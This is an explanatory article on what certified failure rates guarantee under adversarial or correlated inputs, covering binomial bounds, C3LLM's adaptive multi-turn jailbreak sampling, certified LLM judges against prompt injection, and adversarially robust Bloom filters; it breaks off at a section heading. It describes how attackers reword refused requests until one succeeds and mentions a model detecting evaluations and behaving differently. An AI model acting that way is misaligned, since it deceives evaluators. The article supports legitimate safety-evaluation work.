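# What a certified failure rate guarantees when inputs are adversarial or correlated

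## How a failure rate is certified from independent trials

A certified failure rate is an upper limit on how often a system fails, calculated from a sample of its behaviour. Testers draw inputs at random, run the system on each, count the failures, and turn the count into a statement such as "with 95% confidence, this system fails on at most 0.1% of uses". Nuclear engineers use such statements for the software that shuts down reactors. Drug-safety specialists use the same arithmetic to put a limit on the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, and evaluators of AI models have begun to apply it to harmful outputs.

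The arithmetic assumes that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution. People who want a system to fail violate these assumptions by searching for inputs that cause failures, sharing them, and automating the search. What a certified rate guarantees once such people use the system depends on exactly where the arithmetic relies on the assumptions.

### Demands and the operational profile

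Failures are counted per demand. A demand is one use of the system, with one input and the output it produces. The term suits protection systems, which act only when called on. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system, whose probability of failure on demand matters more than its failures per hour.

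For a program with memory, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) treats the whole sequence of inputs between two resets as a single input. By the same reasoning, the natural trial for a chatbot is a complete conversation from a blank start, since the reply to the tenth message depends on the nine before it.

Some inputs turn up far more often than others. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a program's operational profile as the specification of its inputs and their relative frequencies in use, and they tell testers to select test cases in proportion to those frequencies. Write Q(d) for the probability that the next input is d, and f(d) for the probability that the system fails when it receives d. The probability of failure per demand is then

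p = Σ Q(d) × f(d),

an average over all possible inputs, weighted by how often each one arrives.

Ladkin and Littlewood consider only deterministic programs, for which f(d) is always 0 or 1 because a given input always produces the same output. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same question can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time, and f(d) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The formula holds in both cases, provided that each trial uses a fresh input from Q and one fresh output. Running a single input a thousand times gives a good estimate of f(d) for that input but almost no information about p.

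A program has no failure rate of its own, because the rate depends on the input distribution Q. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, says it is misleading to speak of "the" reliability of a program, and that nobody can infer its reliability in one environment from its failures in another. A certified rate therefore applies to a system together with a test distribution, meaning the distribution from which the testers drew their inputs.

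### The bound from a clean test

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability p and no trial affects another. Statisticians call such trials independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short. The number of failures in n trials then follows the binomial distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways of placing k failures among n trials. For a clean test, one with no failures at all, this shrinks to (1 − p)^n.

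A clean test does not show that p is zero, since many small values of p could easily have produced it. What the tester can do is rule out the values under which a clean run would have been improbable, with 5% as the customary line. The largest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* does for adverse events in small clinical trials, gives the 95% upper bound:

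p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is roughly 3/n. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, and notes that regulatory guidance prefers it to spontaneous reports for assigning a frequency to side effects that are discovered only after a drug goes on sale.

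The exact formula gives these numbers of clean trials:

| Claim: the system fails on at most | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of demands | 29 | 44 |
| 1% of demands | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% of demands | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% of demands | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ladkin and Littlewood round the same figures to 3 and 4.6 times a power of ten. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many trials, so the method suits modest targets but becomes impractical well before one failure in a billion.

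In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies zero-failure statistics to AI safety benchmarks and calculates that certifying a harm rate of 1% requires 298 prompts without a failure (strictly 299, since the formula gives 298.07). AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 prompts, is large enough for that claim. Kaur's analysis separately requires the prompts to represent what users will type, and a larger benchmark does not help meet that condition.

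When failures do occur, testers need a more general form of the argument. The usual choice is the interval that Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, introduced for proportions of any kind. To find its upper end, the tester considers higher and higher failure rates and stops at the one under which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would have had only a 5% chance. With no failures this reproduces the formula above. A single failure in 2,995 trials raises the bound from 0.10% to about 0.16%, and a tester who still wants to claim 0.1% after one failure needs about 4,740 trials in all. (Statistical packages often print a two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% at each end. Its upper end after a clean test is about 3.7/n.)

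The Clopper-Pearson interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), its coverage never falls below the stated level, and some regulators insist on exact intervals for that reason. The interval tends to be wider than the stated confidence requires, but for a safety claim, too wide is usually better than too narrow.

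All of this assumes that failures are recognised when they happen. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, with no missed failures and no false alarms. In an AI evaluation the detector is often a grading rule for text, and Kaur points out that a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the measured harm rate even when the model is unchanged. So a certificate has to include its grading rule as well as its test distribution.

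### What the 95% refers to

Clopper and Pearson explained in 1934 that, over repeated samples, limits computed this way are correct in the stated percentage of cases, so the percentage describes the procedure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, write that a program with a failure probability worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

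A 95% confidence level limits how often the test certifies a bad system, but it isn't the probability that a given certificate is true. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 systems, each of which fails on 0.11% of demands. About 37 of them will get through 2,995 trials without a failure, and the laboratory will certify each of these as failing on "at most 0.1%" of demands. All of those certificates will be false, even though the test passed fewer than 5% of the bad systems, as guaranteed.

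Ladkin and Littlewood describe 95% confidence more loosely, as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets its requirement. That claim is about the software itself, so it requires a view of which failure rates were plausible before the test. Bayesian methods start from such a view. Salako and Zhao use a conservative Bayesian method that also doesn't assume the tests are independent. The difference may matter little in practice, since Littlewood and Strigini find that the two approaches generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the assessor starts with extremely strong beliefs.

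### Faults that wait for their input

The method was developed for accidental faults. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that it has been developed for more than forty years and used successfully to assess the protection systems of British nuclear power plants. Littlewood recounts that the original requirement for the protection software at one of these plants, Sizewell B, was fewer than one failure per 10,000 demands. After doubts arose about whether anyone could demonstrate such a figure, a new analysis of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. By the arithmetic above, that change reduces the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence from about 30,000 to about 3,000.

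Some engineers do not accept the method, even for reactors and aircraft. Their basic objection is that software does not wear out, either contains a mistake or does not, and always responds the same way to the same input, so probability seems not to apply. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024) reply in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* that software can be deterministic without being predictable. Littlewood attributes the uncertainty to not knowing which inputs would make the program fail or which inputs will arrive.

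The argument for a reactor depends on the second of these. A fault in the shutdown software has no effect until some combination of readings happens to trigger it, and no adversary is selecting temperatures and pressures to do so. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) adds two features that make the nuclear case unusually favourable. The operators have decades of experience of what their instruments report, and the idealised shutdown device it analyses returns to the same blank state after every command.

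An adaptive attacker, meaning anyone who chooses each input using earlier outputs or knowledge of the system, removes this second uncertainty and tries to reduce the first. Earlier writers anticipated the problem but mostly set it aside. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software with a hidden maintenance mode, switched on by one specific combination of inputs, in which its critical function routinely fails. The maintainers' records don't contain that combination, so the software's history looks excellent. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new installation, the software occasionally fails there, even though the two input distributions are otherwise identical. They note in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the combination could cause "almost-continual loss of intended function", but they treat this as a security question and don't pursue it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), who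 reject most statistical claims about software, make a related point in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that a program with a trigger planted by a malicious actor may work normally for years until the chosen conditions occur, and that no count of past successes reveals the trigger.

### Where search, sharing and change break the argument

The bound rests on more than one assumption, and lumping them together as "i.i.d." hides which of them a given attacker violates.

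The test inputs must be independent of one another. Sharing ideas for inputs can undermine this even before release. Suppose a company collects 3,000 test prompts from volunteers who swap ideas in a chat group, and the collection consists of 30 templates with 100 rewordings each. If all the versions of a template succeed or fail together, the company has run only 30 independent trials, and a test with no failures supports an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, not the 0.1% the company believed it had. Real rewordings will behave less uniformly than that, so the correct bound lies between the two. Accidental failures can also cluster. Salako and Zhao cite programs whose inputs move gradually through a region in which every input causes a failure, so that one failure makes the next more likely.

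Deployed inputs must also follow the test distribution. Ladkin illustrates this with a manufacturer who certifies coins by tossing them indoors in summer, for a customer who will toss them outdoors in winter wind. Ladkin and Littlewood require the two distributions to be identical, not just similar. They even doubt a client's 100 million failure-free hours of an operating system, because they think exactly the same sequences of inputs would have to recur. This is stricter than the binomial model, which allows new inputs if they come from the old distribution. An opinion poll, similarly, doesn't need to question the same people who later vote, only to draw from the same population. But their maintenance-mode example does show that a small change in inputs can cause a large change in failures.

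An adversary who searches for failures shifts the inputs toward those that cause them. Suppose a system fails on one ordinary request in 100,000. It has a 97% chance of passing 2,995 random trials, and for ordinary users the resulting certificate is true with a wide margin. Then someone who wants the system to fail sends a request, reads the refusal, and keeps rewording the request until it gets through on the fortieth attempt. If the successful wording works reliably, that person can now make the system fail at will. The certificate is still true for the test distribution, but it doesn't cover inputs chosen this way, so it puts no bound on the chance that this person's next request will cause a failure.

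Finally, the system in use must be the tested system. If the developer retrains a model a week after certification so that it refuses fewer harmless medical questions, the 2,995 clean trials describe only the old model, and the new one may be better or worse. Daniels and Tudor restrict any reliability claim to the tested version running on the tested hardware, and they would restart the count after every failure. The restart is necessary when engineers repair the fault, because the repaired program is a new one. If engineers leave the program unchanged, they can continue the count and include the failure in the Clopper-Pearson interval.

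A system can also change without an update. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program whose counter overflows on the 65,536th run, after 65,535 perfect ones. Kaur raises the possibility, specific to AI models, that a model could detect an evaluation and behave differently during it, in which case the trials would measure behaviour that does not continue after the test.

There are four main responses to these difficulties. The first is to keep the certified rate but claim it only for a specified input distribution. Security researchers have tended to ask for a stronger guarantee, one that holds for every input an attacker could choose within stated limits. A third response is to replace the failure rate for attackers with a measure of the effort to breach, meaning the time, money, skill or queries an attacker uses before the first success. Finally, those who doubt that any test before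 release can be enough want operators to keep sampling and checking the system for as long as it is in use.

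## The case for certifying a named input distribution

A certificate for a named distribution gives a failure rate only for inputs drawn in one stated way. Attackers do not pick prompts at random, but that doesn't invalidate the certificate. Nor does finding one harmful conversation refute the statement "at most 1% of conversations drawn by this procedure end in a harmful answer", since the statement allows for some failures.

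The arithmetic also works for adversarial inputs. Trials must be independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.), but that distribution can consist of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), misleading conversations, or complete attacks run by a program. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) states that the i.i.d. condition concerns how the test sample relates to later use and leaves the content of the distribution open.

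Another argument is that a probability is the only useful thing to certify for a language model. According to *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025), anyone who searches a large enough space of conversations can get a catastrophic output from any such model. If so, every model has some harmful conversation, but measuring how often one turns up under a fixed procedure can distinguish a safer model from a worse one.

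### How C3LLM turns attacks into a distribution

Wang and colleagues built a framework for this called C3LLM (also titled QRLLM). They took 28 chemical and biological scenarios and 40 cybercrime scenarios from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Each scenario has a target, which is the harmful information the model should withhold. For each target, they had three language models write related but less harmful questions and kept 100 of them.

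Next they link the questions into a graph. An embedding model turns each question into a vector, and the program connects two questions if the cosine similarity of their vectors lies between 0.4 and 0.8, which is close enough to be related without being near-copies. A conversation is then a sequence of five different questions, drawn by one of four rules:

- Random questions: the program picks each question uniformly from those not yet used, and with probability 0.2 puts a jailbreak text in front of it.
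- Path: each question is a neighbour of the previous one in the graph.
- Path to the target: as above, but the last question must come from those most similar to the target.
- Adaptive: after an answer the program favours neighbours closer to the target, and after a refusal it favours neighbours further away, with a weighting of 2.5 to 1.

Every rule gives each possible conversation a definite probability, so a computer can sample from it. Another model, GPT-4o, reads the replies and judges whether any of them reveals the target. The certified quantity is

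P(at least one of the five replies reveals the target),

where the conversation comes from the stated rule. For each scenario and each rule, Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

The adaptive rule may look like a violation of independence, since each question depends on the model's last reply. But nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, so the 50 results are still independent. An adaptive attacker fits inside an i.i.d. test as long as one trial is a whole attack. (The questions that get asked will differ between models, because models refuse different things. What the models have in common in such a test is the attack rule.)

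The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025. These are their results for cybercrime under two of the rules, with each cell giving the median lower limit and the median upper limit over the scenarios:

| Model | Random questions, some with a jailbreak | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8% to 20.5% | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6% to 31.4% | 31.8% to 60.7% |
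| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% to 66.3% | 39.3% to 68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2% to 89.2% | 56.5% to 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1% to 93.5% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of distribution. Claude Sonnet 4's interval rises steeply when the questioner adapts, while DeepSeek-R1's falls, and the two weakest models swap ranks. The subject also matters. For chemical and biological targets, Claude Sonnet 4's median interval is 0.1% to 10.6% under all four rules. Reporting a single "harm rate" for each model without naming the rule and the subject would be close to meaningless.

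Sampling also found more failures than a fixed list did in some cases. Wang and colleagues also ran the questions as fixed five-question sequences and counted how often the certified lower limit exceeded the fixed list's success rate by more than five percentage points. It did so in 22 of 160 combinations of scenario and rule for DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, and in none for Nova Premier. They call the comparison rough because the two methods measure different things.

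The intervals are much better at showing danger than at showing safety. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the upper limit is 7.1%, which is too high to support the claim that a model fails in fewer than one conversation in 20. The medians also aren't a joint guarantee for all the scenarios. The main experiment has 1,632 intervals (68 scenarios, four rules, six models), and at 95% confidence around 80 of them could miss the true value. More samples are the usual remedy for both problems.

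The lower limits also carry over to real attackers more easily than the upper limits do. An attacker can always run the tester's procedure, so if that procedure succeeds at least 72% of the time, the best attacker with the same access succeeds at least that often. An upper limit on the procedure's success rate doesn't limit the best attacker, who can do something the tester didn't try.

### Where the randomness goes

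C3LLM draws whole conversations at random, but a certifier can instead randomize only part of the input. LLMCert-B, an earlier framework by several of the same researchers, certifies bias in single replies by sampling from a distribution of prefixes, which are pieces of text placed in front of the prompts under test. C3LLM's jailbreak layer similarly assembles each prefix at random from a stock of known jailbreak sentences, so the certificate covers an enormous number of variants, not only the few written by hand. It can't cover prefixes built from tricks outside that stock.

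*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies an image classifier's adversarial population risk, which is its failure rate over a population of inputs after an attack algorithm has altered them. A model is (α, ζ)-safe if it passes a statistical test, run on a calibration sample, that its risk is below α, and if the probability of passing when the true risk is above α is less than ζ. With α at 10% and ζ at 5%, a model whose risk under attack exceeds 10% has less than a 5% chance of getting the certificate. To determine whether a model meets the standard, Feng and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching efficiently when each evaluation takes a lot of computation. They tested several sizes of two common types of image model, vision transformers and ResNets, under four published attacks. Vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets, and large models more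 robust than small ones.

PROSAC allows searching within a trial, as C3LLM's adaptive rule does, but keeps the starting inputs random. This answers the objection that certificates only cover passive users. The guarantee still applies only to the attacks the certifier specified, so covering a stronger algorithm developed later would require a new certificate.

### How much a clean result is worth

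Suppose that the testers have named the right distribution. They still have to run enough trials, and Kaur works out when that is feasible. The analysis compares two hypotheses: the system fails at rate p, or it fails at half that rate. A clean test of n prompts is more probable under the lower rate, and the ratio of the two probabilities is

Λ = ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.

The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A clean test of a given size is weaker evidence against the higher rate when the harm is rarer. With p at 1% and the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Λ is about 0.07, so a tester who began at even odds now gives the higher rate a probability of about 7%. With p at 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the same tester's probability falls only from 50% to about 43%.

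Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. Above a harm rate that can be calculated, the ceiling is high enough for ordinary benchmarks to be useful. At a rate of 1%, 95% confidence requires roughly 300 clean prompts, which is well within reach, and 458 are enough for a tenfold shift in the odds.

Below a second calculable rate, no affordable benchmark helps. If nobody can run more than N prompts, and a result has to multiply the odds by τ or less to count as informative, then the boundary is approximately

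p_min = −ln τ / (N × 0.5).

For N = 100,000 and a halving of the odds, this comes to 0.0014%, or one failure in about 72,000 prompts. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category of chemical, biological or nuclear harm is rarer than this, because the base rates are disputed and largely unmeasured. If one is, the advice is to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. (Forecasts that extrapolate from small samples to rare behaviour are one candidate.)

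In this result, "uninformative" refers only to telling a rate from half that rate, and the boundary moves if the tester picks another comparison or another τ. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% but 92,097 at 0.01%. A tester can still compute an upper confidence bound at any sample size. A clean run of AdvBench gives an upper bound of 0.57% however rare the harm is, and Kaur recommends that laboratories report this figure instead of writing that they observed no harmful outputs.

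Kaur also extends the analysis to skilled attackers by counting a whole attack campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each adjusted to the last reply. Independent repetition means starting the campaign again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign is as strong evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns in a row are weaker evidence than that single one.

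Those percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a laboratory has to run the campaign against a reference model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory publishes the result. The campaigns also need to resemble those of future attackers. A certificate based on 299 failed campaigns by contractors with two days each would cover only attacks by similar contractors with the same amount of time.

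### Certified judges and the limits their designers state

Many AI systems use a second model as a judge that reads a request or reply and decides whether to block it. Two papers from 2026 certify how often such judges make mistakes. Both are useful here because they specify exactly what would void the certificate.

Lamb and colleagues certify judges without setting aside any test data. A judge's performance on its training examples is normally unreliable evidence, since it can memorise them. Their bound, from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes, corrects for this with a penalty for complexity. They freeze an existing judge, train a small add-on to it, compress the add-on, and count the bits needed to write it down. The penalty is roughly the number of bits divided by the number of examples. An 80-bit add-on has little room to memorise hundreds of examples, so good performance on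 them is probably not due to memorisation.

Their formula would give an upper bound of about 8% for an 80-bit add-on that made no mistakes on 792 examples. An error-free test on 792 fresh examples would give 0.4%, so reusing the training data loosens the bound. In the experiments on BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 examples, the most compressed judges had certified error rates of at most 17% to 23%, while the standard add-ons were so long that their bound was 100%. Lamb and colleagues also obtained meaningful bounds on Egida, a dataset made up entirely of jailbreak attempts. This is the clearest demonstration so far that hostile inputs don't in themselves prevent certification.

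The guarantee holds, however, only if the model being judged, its decoding settings, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts all stay as they were during certification. Changing any of them creates a new distribution and requires a new calculation. The study does not cover the effect of such shifts. It tested judges with up to 8 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether larger ones would get equally tight bounds.

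*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) certifies the judge's instructions instead of its weights. The user sets a maximum missed-attack rate, which is the share of malicious inputs that the judge lets through. In the simpler of the paper's two methods, a program writes 20 candidate instructions using training data, and the researchers test each one on fresh attacks. They compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each candidate's missed-attack rate and discard the candidates whose bound is above the maximum. From the rest, they pick the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests.

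With 20 candidates, a bad one could pass by luck. The researchers therefore use a stricter confidence level for each candidate, which keeps the overall chance of certifying any bad one to at most 10%. Their other method uses the test results to write new instructions. It gives the writing program only coarse information about the protected sample, because a program with full access could fit its instructions to the particular attacks in that sample.

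In the experiments on prompt injection (malicious instructions placed in text that a model reads), every certified judge stayed within its limit of 10%, 20% or 30% on a further set of test data. The simpler method found no judge it could certify in four of the twelve settings and correctly returned none. The feedback method found one in all twelve.

Jawad and colleagues let attackers make up to 100 attempts at each goal. One judge produced by an ordinary prompt optimiser, with no certificate, missed 80% of attacks by the fortieth attempt. Their own judge, certified at 10% for single attempts, missed at most 7% through all 100. They call this test a diagnostic and state that the guarantee does not cover repeated attempts or adaptive adversaries. They also warn that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judge model can invalidate the certificate.

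### From the test distribution to other inputs

A certificate for one input distribution does not bound the failure rate under another unless something connects the two. Ladkin and Littlewood's example of a hidden maintenance mode shows why, and Kaur gives the extreme case, in which testing finds no failures but nearly every real use fails.

Two simple assumptions supply a connection. Write T(d) for the probability that the test draws input d, and U(d) for the probability that d arrives in use. As before, f(d) is the probability that the system fails on d. The true failure rates are

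p_T = Σ T(d) × f(d) in the test, and p_U = Σ U(d) × f(d) in use.

Suppose that no input is more than M times as likely in use as in the test, so that U(d) ≤ M × T(d) for every d. Replacing each U(d) in the sum by the larger quantity M × T(d) gives

p_U ≤ Σ M × T(d) × f(d) = M × p_T.

For example, a tester certifies a medical chatbot on a sample in which 10% of questions concern drug doses. In use, 30% do, but the mix of questions within the dose group and within the rest is unchanged. Dose questions are then three times as likely as in the test and the rest are less likely, so M = 3. A certified rate of 0.1% becomes 0.3%, with the same confidence.

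The other assumption limits the total variation distance between the distributions. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. Call it δ. The difference between the failure rates is

p_U − p_T = Σ (U(d) − T(d)) × f(d).

Only inputs that are more common in use than in the test can make this sum positive, and f(d) is never more than 1. So the sum is at most the total excess probability of those inputs, which is δ, and

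p_U ≤ p_T + δ.

This bound is useless for the medical chatbot. The share of dose questions rose by 20 percentage points, so δ = 20% and the bound on the failure rate is 20.1%. The bound is more useful when a small share of the traffic is entirely new. If 1% of inputs are of a kind that could not have appeared in the test, no finite M exists, but δ is at most 1% and the failure rate in use is at most 1.1%.

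Neither M nor δ comes from the certificate, and both are hard to establish for free text. Nearly every long prompt is new, so a sample can't show that all prompts are at most three times as likely in deployment as in the test. Somebody has to argue for M or δ from knowledge of how users and traffic change. Because δ is added to the certified rate, supporting a claimed failure rate of 0.1% also requires the two distributions to agree to within about 0.1%.

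### What happens when the attacker chooses

The M bound was derived for inputs drawn from a fixed distribution, but it can survive an adaptive attacker. Let the attacker choose each input after seeing all the earlier inputs and outputs, and suppose that the system resets between demands. Suppose also that, whatever has happened so far, the probability that the next input is d never exceeds M × T(d). Then, given any history, the probability that the next demand fails is

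Σ P(next input is d | history) × f(d) ≤ M × p_T.

This holds for every history, so it also holds on average over histories. Expected values add up whether or not the events are independent, so the expected number of failures in n demands is at most n × M × p_T. With M = 3, a true test rate of 0.1% and 10,000 demands, the expected number is at most 30, however the attacker uses the replies. Under the same condition, the number of failures is no more likely to exceed any given value than it would be in n independent trials, each with failure probability M × p_T.

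The condition must hold "whatever has happened so far", which is hard to satisfy because an attacker who has found an input that works will send it again with probability 1. M must then be at least 1/T(d) for that input. Under C3LLM's random rule without the jailbreak texts, any given sequence of five questions out of 100 has about one chance in 9 billion of being drawn. If an attacker repeats one successful sequence, M must be about 9 billion, so the bound on the failure rate is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. If the test could never have drawn the input, no finite M is large enough.

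A certified failure rate can still give a useful bound when an attacker chooses the inputs freely, provided every possible input made up a reasonable share of the test. Suppose a ticket machine has 50 buttons and returns to the same state after each press, and testers pressed the buttons equally often. An attacker who always presses the worst button presses it 50 times as often as the testers did, so M = 50. If the true failure rate in the test is 0.01%, the attacker causes a failure on at most 0.5% of presses. Free text has too many possible inputs for each to get a reasonable share of the test, and M grows without limit as the attacker's chosen input becomes rarer in the test.

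A certificate for a named input distribution can cover attackers who sample from a stated procedure, even an adaptive one. It can also be extended to attackers whose input probabilities stay within a known factor of that procedure's, but it does not cover an attacker who can choose any text.

### How large is the hostile share?

Most services have ordinary users and attackers at the same time. For an overall failure rate, the operator needs to know how common the attackers are. Suppose that ordinary use fails on 0.1% of demands, that 1% of demands are hostile, and that half of the hostile demands succeed. The overall rate is

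0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.599%,

or about 0.6%. That is six times the rate for ordinary use, and attackers cause more than four-fifths of the failures. (The total variation bound gave 1.1% for the same 1% of new inputs, because it has to allow for every one of them succeeding.) The result depends heavily on the hostile share:

| Hostile share of demands | Overall failure rate | Part of the failures caused by attackers |
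|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.105% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 33% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 83% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 98% |

The 50% in this calculation is a success rate per demand. Published attack success rates usually measure the share of goals achieved within some number of attempts, which can be much higher. An attacker who reaches every goal but needs 40 attempts for each has an attack success rate of 100% and succeeds on 2.5% of demands.

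It helps to certify failure rates for ordinary use and for attacks separately. The missed-attack rate that Jawad and colleagues bound already counts only malicious inputs. If attacks double in number but keep the same mix, that certificate stays valid, while a certificate for the overall rate does not. An operator with one bound for ordinary use and another for a stated population of attacks can bound the overall failure rate for any share of hostile inputs. If each bound holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

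There is little public evidence on what share of real queries is hostile. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was about 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks, but only about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and user queries. So the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary traffic. Their designers meant them to resemble attacks, and the comparison provides little evidence of how well they do. It also does not show how frequent attacks are. Kaur knows of no large public corpus of real adversarial traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

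Operators can count hostile demands in their logs only if they recognise them. They are most likely to miss the best-disguised attacks, so their counts will tend to be too low. The hostile share can also change overnight. With the failure rates assumed above, an operator who promises an overall failure rate of 0.2% is relying on the hostile share staying below about 0.2%. On a service with a million demands a day, that is 2,000 demands, which one person with a script can send in a few hours.

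## The case for guarantees that hold against every attacker

An attacker needs only one input that works, so security researchers think a low average failure rate offers little protection. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a million, and people could send it a trillion different prompts, then there are a million working prompts that an attacker could find.

An average failure rate also depends on the share of demands that are hostile, which attackers control. Security researchers prefer a guarantee that no attacker, whatever the strategy, succeeds with more than some small probability. That bound stays the same whether one user in a million is hostile or all of them are.

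A guarantee against every attacker still has to limit what the attacker can do, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every input. The usual limits are on computing time, the number of queries, or how much of an input the attacker may change.

### Security as a game

Cryptographers write a guarantee of this kind as a game. In its general form it has three steps:

1. The designer draws some secret random values, such as a key, and uses them to set up the system.
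2. The attacker sends up to t queries and chooses each one after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.
3. The attacker submits a final input and wins if the system fails on it.

The system is secure if every attacker within the limits wins with probability at most ε. The number t is the attacker's query budget.

Unlike a certified rate, the game requires no assumption about how the attacker picks inputs. Its probabilities come from secret values, which the designer decides how to draw, and from any random choices the attacker makes.

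### Bloom filters and users who see the answers

A data structure called a Bloom filter shows how much difference this makes. It stores a set of items, such as a list of approved email addresses, in very little memory. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) describes the standard version as a string of m bits with k hash functions, each of which assigns every possible item to one of the m positions. The program stores an item by setting the bits at its k positions to 1, and looks it up by checking whether all of those bits are 1.

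An item in the set always passes this check. An item outside the set can also pass, as a false positive, if other items have set all of its bits. Tolerating these errors saves a lot of space. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the theoretical minimum is about 10 bits per item, however long the items are.

The ordinary guarantee is that for any item x outside the set,

P(the filter accepts x) ≤ ε,

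where the probability is over the random choice of hash functions at setup. It holds for every x, which sounds like protection against attackers already. But whoever picks x must do so without any knowledge of the random choice. After setup the hash functions usually stay fixed, so each outside item is either a permanent false positive or never one.

Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, studied Bloom filters whose answers are visible to users. In one of their examples, a mail server keeps its approved senders in a Bloom filter and marks mail from everyone else as spam. A spammer can open new accounts, write from each of them to a private mailbox, and see which messages arrive. If ε is 0.1%, roughly one address in 1,000 gets through, and the spammer can use that address from then on. The filter's error rate on this spammer's mail is then 100%, even though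 its error rate on random addresses is still 0.1%.

Their definition follows the game above. The attacker chooses the set of n items, the program builds the filter, and the attacker makes up to t adaptive queries. The attacker then names an item that is not in the set and was not already queried, and wins if that item is a false positive. A filter is (n, t, ε)-resilient if every attacker with realistic computing power (technically, polynomial running time) wins with probability at most ε.

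After t queries to a resilient filter, an attacker does no better on a new item than on the first. Attackers can still succeed by chance, but the bound applies to each new query in turn, so the expected number of false positives among 1,000 new items is at most 1,000 × ε, or one if ε is 0.1%. The definition doesn't count repeated queries, so it doesn't limit how often the spammer can reuse a working address. Naor and Yogev point out that an abused address is easy to block, so a spammer wants a large supply of fresh ones. In another of their examples, a web cache, a false positive works only once, because the cache then stores the page. A prompt that works on a chatbot may keep working for months, so the guarantee would need a blocklist or a patch alongside it.

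Naor and Yogev's main result is that resilient filters can use less memory than a full list if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

Half of the proof is a construction in which the program scrambles each item with a secret key before storing it or looking it up. The scrambled items look random to anyone without the key, so a carefully chosen item is no more likely to be a false positive than any other. This works for any Bloom filter and adds only the length of the key to its memory. Naor and Yogev's version, which uses the AES encryption standard, is about as fast as an unprotected filter.

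The other half is an attack that would work if one-way functions did not exist. An attacker could query random items and use the answers to find a setup that would have produced them. The attacker could then search this private copy for false positives without querying the real filter.

Naor and Yogev also built a filter that withstands attackers with unlimited computing power who make at most t queries. It needs on the order of n log(1/ε) + t bits, so its memory grows with t.

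The construction can't be applied directly to a language model. A Bloom filter only has to recognise identical items, so scrambling them does no harm, but a language model depends on the meaning of its input. Its designers need randomness that disrupts an attack while preserving that meaning.

### Adding noise after the attacker has moved

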